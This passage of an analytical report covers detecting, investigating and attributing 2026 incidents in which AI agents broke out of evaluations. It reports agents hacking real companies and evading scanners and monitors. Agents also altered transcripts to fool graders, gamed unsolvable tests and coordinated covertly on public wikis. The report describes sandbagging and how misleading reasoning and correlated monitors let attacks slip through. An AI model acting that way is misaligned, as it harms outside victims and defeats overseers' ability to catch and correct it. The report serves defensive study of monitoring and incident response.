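| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions; about 50% with the reasoning removed | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

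The cyber classifiers did best, but they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, because they detect hacking in general and the exercise itself involved hacking. Evaluators switch them off for this reason. Auto mode largely missed the research model's attack, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise and the monitor had instructions to allow those.

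Anthropic also says that its new blocking monitors catch these incidents reliably. That is encouraging, but the company built them after the incidents and with this kind of behaviour in mind, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

An agent's run can look unacceptable as a whole even when each step looks acceptable. For example, an agent might open a customer list, save a copy, compress it and email it to an outside address, with permission for each step. OpenAI drew the same lesson from the model that split its token. It paused internal use of the model while it built a monitor that follows the entire run.

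This monitor checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It didn't run because it timed out, so OpenAI's severity rating seems too low. OpenAI does not give the number of catches, misses or false alarms. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

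Long runs are especially difficult for monitors that judge one action at a time, because false alarms accumulate. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely contained about 2,000 actions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, with independent errors. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of that length is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A monitor that gives a single verdict on the whole run avoids this problem, but it has to process a very long record and may need to see much of the run before the pattern becomes clear. Anthropic's incident runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

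### Human review

People can find out things that are not in the trace, for example by asking a colleague whether she approved an action, but they are the slowest and most expensive part of the process.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If the monitors identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This seems the right default, because an uncertain reviewer might otherwise let the run continue. But the two periods add up to an hour, and the malicious package was on PyPI for less time than that, so human review can't replace blocking when harm happens this fast.

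Reviewers also make mistakes. At Anthropic, staff check training environments that automated monitors have flagged, for instance because a model could cheat in them. The company reports that reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, flawed environments were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. People who review agent incidents face a similar temptation to dismiss flags, since nearly all the flags they see may be false.

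### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when incidents are rare. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six were problem runs and the other 141,000, we will assume, were harmless. A monitor that caught every problem run and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones would raise 6 true alarms and 1,410 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, would be 6 ÷ 1,416, or about 0.4%. At 15 minutes per alarm, a person would need 354 hours to check them all.

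Now suppose a second monitor with the same error rate reads only the flagged runs. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it also flags 1% of the 1,410 false alarms, or about 14. Precision rises to about 30%, and a person can check the remaining 20 runs in five hours.

| Setup | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,410 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 14 | 6 | 30% |
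| Two monitors, where the second repeats half of the first one's errors | 705 | 6 | 0.8% |

The bottom row is probably closer to what happens in practice. Two monitors often read the same text and may be models from the same developer with similar training, so they will tend to misclassify the same runs. For example, an authorised hacking exercise looks like an attack to almost any monitor that has no information about the authorisation.

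The calculation also assumes that each monitor catches every problem run. If each catches only 90%, and their misses are independent, both will flag 81% of problem runs, or about five of the six. Requiring both monitors to flag a run therefore reduces false alarms but misses more real problems.

The first pass of Anthropic's wider search kept 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. It searched for internet access, not misconduct, so these were not false alarms in the usual sense. If a second pass had wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have had to read about 92,000 transcripts to find seven problem runs. At this scale, the second pass needs a false-positive rate far below 1%.

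The best way to make errors more independent is to give the monitors different evidence. One could read the trace while another checks network records, which show the connections a run made regardless of what the model wrote. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to tell the monitor what is in scope for the exercise. The scope should prevent many false alarms, because the monitor can then distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on somebody else.

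### How far to trust the reasoning trace

Reasoning traces have helped in several of these cases. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was splitting the token to get around the scanner. Anthropic's offline monitor would likely have missed the research model's attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

The Mythos 5 incident, however, is the strongest evidence that an agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the offline monitor to treat the attack as permitted. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of about 1%.

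In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. By then, researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 transcript from various points while changing the evidence in it. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown single tool outputs from the run, without the earlier context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model's statements about being in a simulation were a poor guide to what it would do.

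One practical response would be to run the offline monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either version flags the run. On Anthropic's figures, the version without reasoning would have caught Mythos 5 and the version with reasoning would have caught the research model. This would use up to twice as much computing power and could double the false alarms, to as many as 2,820 in the example above.

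Reasoning traces may also become less informative as models change. "Monitorability" is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the drop as "substantial".

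*Astra is hard to monitor* describes two ways OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability. The standard evaluations left the model's behaviour alone, while the adversarial tests gave it an incentive to evade the monitor. Monitorability fell in the standard evaluations, so the decline does not depend entirely on asking the model to hide something. The most worrying results came from the adversarial tests, where Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

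OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This figure is hard to interpret, because if the monitors relied on reasoning traces, some of the difference could come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI also admits that it would probably not catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed, which casts some doubt on the monitorability tests.

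Developers can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor by training the model on how that reasoning looks. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid this, but both have done it by accident. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though it could not rule out subtler effects and would expect a loss with enough of this training.

A model's architecture can also affect how much of its reasoning appears in its records. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes the model's internal state through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model writes anything down. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

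Reasoning traces are still worth monitoring for now, but a monitor should give more weight to statements that incriminate the model than to statements that excuse it. If a model writes that it is evading a scanner, that is strong evidence against it. If it writes that its target is only a simulation, the monitor should still raise any alarm that the model's actions would otherwise trigger, because the statement is only weak evidence in the model's favour.

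### The first response to an alert

When an alert looks real, whoever runs the agent has to pause it, revoke its credentials, preserve the evidence and notify the people who need to act. A developer or host can do some of this for its customers, but a deployer that runs a downloaded model has to do all of it itself.

**Pausing the agent** is usually better than shutting it down, which may erase its working memory. Other runs with the same setup need to stop too, as the four Opus 4.7 runs show. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review, before it had confirmed any incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet.

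Somebody should also test the stop mechanism beforehand. In the January incident, the Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluation software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and the run ended only when the token budget ran out.

**Revoking credentials** covers the agent's own passwords and tokens and any others it has picked up. Mythos 5 had sent the security company's credentials to an online collection point it had set up. Pausing the model would have left them there, and only the security company could invalidate them. The Opus 4.6 version had also changed the settings of the machine it entered to make access easier, so the owner had to undo those changes as well as replace passwords.

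Listing each agent's credentials in advance saves time here, and so does having fewer agents. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), the US National Security Agency and agencies from four allied countries released guidance on adopting agentic AI. The guidance, available on the Australian Signals Directorate's website, suggests that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, or drop low-value processes, since this may be less risky than using an agent.

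Before anyone restarts or repairs a machine, someone should copy the trace, the agent's memory and files, and the network records, and suspend any automatic deletion. Deleting an account to revoke its credentials may also delete its history, but disabling the account avoids this.

The alert should go first to people with the authority to stop the agent, and then to anyone outside who has to protect themselves. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and contacted Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. When an attack is still under way, pausing the agent comes first. In old cases like these, the agent stopped long ago but the stolen credentials may still work, so the most urgent step is to warn their owner, even on a weekend.

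## Incidents first noticed by outsiders

Anthropic found the break-ins by its models in its own records, before the victims it contacted knew about them. In two other cases in 2026, outsiders noticed first. Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems and announced it four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Independent researchers found thousands of messages that agents had left on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers, and published their findings about nine weeks after the last message. An outsider usually sees what an agent did but doesn't have the trace of its run, so working out whose agent it was can be harder than noticing that something is wrong.

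### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company discovered the intrusion when this system connected several signals. Staff detected it "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July, after the intruder had spent the weekend moving through internal systems. The company then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

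Staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. The agents assembled a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from activity meant to distract. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with frontier models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. An investigator has to submit real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face does not name the providers and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run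 themselves before they need it.

Investigators working inside OpenAI later had the same problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that cyber classifiers hindered their analysis until OpenAI gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. A victim who hasn't already arranged such access with a provider can't count on getting it during an attack.

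On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The intruder had worked from a machine elsewhere on the internet, and Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. They matched these logs with the company's own records and used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the encrypted parts. They recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, with 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, on Saturday 11 July.

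The true total may be higher, since staff could count only what they recovered. They were also fortunate to have access to the agents' logs. Hugging Face would have missed much of the preparation if it had relied only on its own records, because that work took place on other companies' machines.

Hugging Face's view of the incident was incomplete. On 16 July it could not tell whether the intruder was a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. Its later reconstruction refers to "the agent", although Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal the solutions to a test, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence of motive, but an outsider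 has to guess the motive from the agents' commands.

### How OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents

OpenAI had several earlier chances to discover the problem. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, except those of the first and last recovered actions, which come from Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
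| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network; staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that somebody has gained administrator control of an internal software repository, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July | Earliest action that Hugging Face later recovers |
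| 11 July | Agents obtain the first data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Last action that Hugging Face recovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence |
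| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

The alert on 27 June looks like the best missed opportunity. The responders worked out that agents were using the software repository as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

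OpenAI now has a monitor that reads agents' reasoning. The company says the monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run. In June, people investigated a correct alert and decided the run could continue. Under a new rule, staff must pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. This rule addresses that weakness more directly than the monitor does.

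The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own research systems, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. While cleaning up, responders found an account at an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software repository.

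The credentials are the strongest of these matches, because the two companies identified them independently, one at the source of the attack and the other at its target. OpenAI's network name alone would have been weaker evidence, since an outside criminal could have broken into OpenAI and worked from there. Together with OpenAI's records of its own evaluations, the three matches make any other explanation unlikely.

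Published dates for the intrusion differ mostly because Hugging Face and OpenAI count from different events. Hugging Face starts on 9 July, when the agents were still on other companies' machines, and OpenAI dates the compromise itself to 11–13 July. OpenAI's own accounts also differ by a day on the date of its enquiry as a customer. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, while OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July.

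### What the August investigations could not examine

OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published the 91-page report by Wijk and colleagues. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

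They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received test tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to fool the scoring software. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

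OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how much damage was done, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Fortune (2026) and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report both gave the period under review as 7–13 July. The report gives OpenAI's period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

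The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, for a total of about 1,300 excluding duplicates. To check coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

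What remained out of reach was often what they would have needed to test OpenAI's account:

- They saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software repository with an empty one. OpenAI says it preserved the old repository's storage, so more of this evidence may exist.
- They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
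- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to its systems. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

The agents expected the scoring software to read their transcripts, so they experimented with making a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contain such substitutions, all small and easy to spot. OpenAI writes in its report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That statement is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two refer to different attempts or logs.

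The researchers had too much text to read it all themselves, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes that the researchers noticed late, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One copy described how an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

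OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers say that, apart from cases they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected their editing, but say it didn't affect their findings. Their account of the agents' behaviour seems reliable in outline because it rests on many messages and transcripts, but it isn't enough to determine how well OpenAI handled the incident.

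### DseWiki

On 4 September, nine days after these reports, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, about agents that had used public wikis to help each other with timed research tasks. The case gave some reason to suspect the wider pattern that the investigation had left out. Willison (2026) summarises their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

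The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 47 seconds. When they noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

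The moderator had therefore detected the incident within ten days, but had no particular reason to suspect AI agents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the four researchers looked for other places where agents might have left traces. They reasoned that an agent with restricted web access would need sites that accept changes through requests that normally only read a page. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of software allow this. Its list included old forums and wikis, and the second wiki program on it was the software behind DseWiki. They then used a script to help find real sites.

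This is a clever way to search because it doesn't require a victim to complain first. But it covers only the kinds of site that the searchers think of, and only public messages. It would have missed agents that used a private chat service.

Several pieces of evidence pointed to OpenAI:

- The accounts described themselves as agents, and tbreak reports that about half had names suggesting a connection with OpenAI.
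- About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*.
- Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki, including 33 such addresses on 26 June, four days after the main activity stopped.

Each of these clues is open to doubt. Anyone can choose a name that mentions OpenAI, and Azure has many customers. The visits are stronger evidence, because few people would have had a reason to look at a nearly abandoned German wiki then. But they might show only that OpenAI's staff had heard about strange posts there. Willison presumes that the activity stopped because OpenAI shut the agents down, but outsiders would have seen the same thing if a training run had simply ended.

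Together, the clues make OpenAI by far the most likely source. Reuters also cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks without making it public. OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. Neither statement addresses whose agents were involved.

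The published counts vary. Von Arx and colleagues attribute 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents between May and July. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, noze gives roughly 17,000 for DseWiki, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The figures most likely differ because they measure different things. The 18,000 is a total for all posts, which may include test edits and other wikis, and a count of only the edits that the researchers could attribute to agents will be lower than a count of all edits. The number of names is also an unreliable measure of the number of agents, since one agent can use several names and two agents can use the same one. The researchers published their data, so others can recount the edits using their own rules.

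Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits. The counts again differed, with Reuters reporting at least 10 more sites and Fortune (2026) reporting 12. Many of the sites were obscure, and several owners did not answer messages from Reuters. If the messages on a new site resemble those on DseWiki, that is stronger evidence that the same group of agents used both sites than that either site is connected to OpenAI.

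### Server logs and traffic patterns

Most organisations that suspect an AI agent has visited their site will start with their server logs, which normally record the time of each request, the address it came from and the page requested. Very fast or continuous activity suggests automation, and requests that change sensibly in response to each result suggest a language model, but neither pattern identifies the agent's operator.

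A network address can identify the operator if it belongs to that company alone, but a cloud address usually identifies only the cloud provider. Suppose that 98.5% of visits by OpenAI's agents come from Azure, and that 20% of other automated visits do too. An Azure address then raises the odds that a visitor belongs to OpenAI by a factor of 98.5 ÷ 20, or about five. Odds of 1 to 100 would rise to only about 1 to 20. A thousand more Azure visits from the same visitor would barely change this, because any one customer's visits tend to come from the same cloud provider.

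Similar behaviour can also wrongly suggest that incidents are linked. The agents on OpenAI's internal message board began their messages with "zz", which resembles the "ZZZ" pages on DseWiki, but the reasons were probably different. Wijk and colleagues think the internal agents did this because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, putting "zz" messages first, while the DseWiki agents used "ZZZ" to stay ahead of a moderator who was deleting pages from A onwards.

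Fortune reports that a public page of website statistics at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests included somebody's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data. The key is a lead for investigators, but it doesn't prove that its owner was responsible, because almost anyone could obtain such keys and some owners guarded them badly.

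Attribution becomes close to certain when the operator's and the victim's records agree on something that few others could know, such as the Hugging Face credentials. An operator that refuses to cooperate can withhold its records, including the agents' traces, its list of addresses and the names of the staff who started the run, but it can't remove the victim's logs. The cloud provider should also know which customer was using an address at a given time, so an authority with the power to demand that record may still be able to identify the operator.

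### Decoys

A decoy is something that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, such as a fake server or a password to an account that holds nothing. Decoys therefore produce few false alarms. Any login with a decoy password deserves attention, whereas an ordinary login might come from a legitimate user or an intruder.

Decoy credentials might have given Hugging Face an earlier warning. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset at 09:41 on 10 July and checked that they worked. The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 the next morning. If Hugging Face had planted a decoy in the same dataset, and the agents had tested it too, its staff might have had about 19 hours' warning. They would still have had to recognise the alert as urgent, even though ordinary criminals also test leaked credentials.

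Some decoys can help distinguish a language model from a person or a simple program. The owner of a fake server might hide an instruction in its text for any AI system to send back a particular word. A simple program will ignore the instruction, and most people will never see it. If the word comes back within a second or two, a language model probably read the page. That model could belong to a criminal, a search company or a curious researcher. Asking the model which company made it adds little, because it can be wrong or have instructions to give a false answer.

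A decoy proves only that somebody took the bait, but unique bait can support attribution to a particular operator. For example, a website can give each visitor a different fake password. If one of those passwords later turns up in an operator's trace or in an account the operator controls, it links the operator to a single visit. However, an uncooperative operator can withhold the trace, and can train or instruct its agents to avoid suspicious material.

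Decoys work better on the operator's own network, where the operator already knows whose agents are running and needs the decoy only to find out which one has gone where it shouldn't. OpenAI plans to add decoys to its research systems, where it can connect an alert to a particular run.

### Agent identifiers and signed requests

An agent identifier is a label that shows a website which agent, or which operator's agent, is making a request. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes identifiers as one of three ways to make agents easier to oversee, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. The simplest identifier is a line of text in the request. It helps when everyone is honest, but anyone can copy it, as with the account names on DseWiki.

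A digital signature is much harder to fake. The operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy version, the operator publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a request represented by the number 4, it calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The website calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the request. If somebody changes the request to 5, the numbers no longer match. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the secret 7 from numbers this small.

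A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed the request, but not which model produced it, who gave the agent its task or whether the agent was doing what that person wanted. An intruder may have stolen the key. If many agents share one key, the signature also can't show which of them acted. At OpenAI, many research runs used the same credential for the company's software repository. A separate key or number for each run would let the operator find the right trace quickly, without revealing the user's identity to the website.

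An uncooperative operator can leave its agents' requests unsigned. A website could refuse all unsigned requests from automated visitors, but it would first have to recognise them as automated, and it would turn away many harmless programs that have never used signatures. An operator that signs its requests can still refuse to reveal who was behind a particular run.

Signatures would probably have done little to identify the agents at Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had signed all its normal traffic. The agents worked through a machine that belonged to somebody else, and requests from that machine would not have carried OpenAI's signature. Signed requests help websites recognise agents that stay within their operator's systems, but an agent that escapes those systems can send requests without the signature.

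## Finding incidents when the model's weights are public

OpenAI could confirm that its agents had broken into Hugging Face because it still had the agents' traces. If a stranger had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face would have seen much the same activity in its logs, but no developer would have had a matching record. Investigators would then have to rely on other sources, most of which exist for different purposes.

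### What the developer can no longer do

Two versions of a Meta model illustrate the difference. Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a mistake by Irregular, the testing company that also worked with Anthropic. The model altered an outside company's internal systems, which Meta disclosed on 5 August 2026. At the time, Meta was planning to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

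Suppose an agent breaks into a small firm's server, and the firm suspects it runs on a Meta model. If the model is version 1.1, Meta could search its logs for the server's address, identify the account that made the calls, suspend it, and look for the same behaviour in other customers' runs. Meta could then change the model or its filters for all users.

When someone runs a downloaded copy of version 1.2, Meta has no logs to search, so it can't rule out that its model was involved. It may be able to learn who downloaded the weights, but a download in September is weak evidence of who carried out a break-in in November, and the downloader may have passed the file on. Meta also can't suspend an account or make anyone install a safer version.

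Meta would also miss failed attempts at misuse. The developer of a closed model can learn from refusals and blocked requests what people are trying to do with it, often before anyone succeeds. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters, and MacCarthy notes that people can sometimes remove a model's built-in safety controls in minutes.

Related incidents also become harder to connect. Anthropic could see that four runs of Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company because it held all four transcripts. If four unconnected users had run the model on their own machines, each would have seen at most one of the runs.

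Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open-weight models, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. These measures may prevent some incidents, but they don't help detect the ones that still occur.

### Who still has records

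In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model sees so little of the evidence. Each party in the chain has some of it but no reason to collect the rest.

| Source | What it can show | What it has little reason to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Which account used which model, and when; the text of requests and answers, if the host stores them | Text it doesn't need for billing; what the agent's tools did on the customer's side |
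| Deployer | The whole trace, if the scaffold saves it | Evidence that could make it liable; detailed logs of runs that seemed to go well |
| Model repository | Which versions exist, who uploaded them and how often people download them | What people do with a model after downloading it |
| Tool or package registry | Which tools exist and how often people install them | Each use of a tool, and which model was using it |
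| Network defender | Connections, logins and changed files on its own network | Which model the intruder used, once the intruder is gone |
| User or affected party | The harm, and often its first signs | Technical details such as the model's version |

When a model's weights are public, the companies that host it for customers come closest to filling the developer's role in finding incidents. A host that charges by the token has to count tokens and know which account to bill, but it doesn't have to read prompts or outputs. Reading them would cost money and might put off customers who chose an open model for privacy. Billing records can still help an investigation. If a victim's log shows that an agent was active from 02:10 to 05:40, a host could search for accounts with heavy use in exactly those hours, although a large host might find many.

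Reports about open-weight models should name the host as well as the developer, because hosts may use different settings or filters, and the same test could then give different results. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists both in an entry on Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with Moonshot AI as the developer and Together AI as the deployer. The entry concerns a test of whether the model would repeat text from its training data, which it failed in three of nine attempts.

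Reports from users and victims are the only source of evidence that doesn't depend on someone having turned on logging. But an agent's victims rarely know which model was involved, so they don't know which developer to tell.

### Download counts and agent tools

Public download counts are easy to obtain but don't reliably show how much a model is used. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times as large as others. One download may supply a thousand machines, while an automated system may download the same file every morning. A sudden rise in downloads suggests that a model is spreading, but not that anyone is misusing it.

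Cloud companies and model repositories such as Hugging Face are sensible places for an investigator to ask for records. MacCarthy argues that anyone who wants a dangerous open model has to get the weights from a repository or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both. He overstates this, since people can pass copies to each other directly.

The public can also see some of the tools that agents use. Stein (2026) collected 177,436 of these tools for *How are AI agents used?*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as tools for reading and sending email. Stein found servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 on the code-sharing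 site GitHub and in a registry called Smithery, and had a language model sort the tools by what they allow an agent to do. Fourteen people checked samples of the sorting and agreed with it 81% of the time.

Tools that change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending money, grew from 27% to 65% of use over the period. They made up only 36% of published tools, so users favoured them. Tools for open-ended settings, such as those that control a whole web browser, were 14% of published tools and 45% of use.

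"Use" here means downloads from two package registries, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. These figures count installations rather than the calls an agent makes, and they leave out private copies and tools that run on someone else's server. They also don't show which model an agent used, so we can't tell from the study how much of the growth involves open-weight models. Matias and Zhang write that hundreds of thousands of agent tools had been "deployed and downloaded" by early 2026, which is more than these data support.

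The registries may be most useful as an early warning. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein tried out this monitoring with the UK's financial authorities to track tools that let agents make financial transactions. After an incident, a registry could show how many times people had installed the tool involved and, for some packages, in which countries. The public figures don't identify who installed it, so they can't be used to warn those people.

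### A worm that runs its own model

None of these sources would help much if an attacker ran the model on the victims' own computers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a program that does this and tested it on an isolated virtual network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

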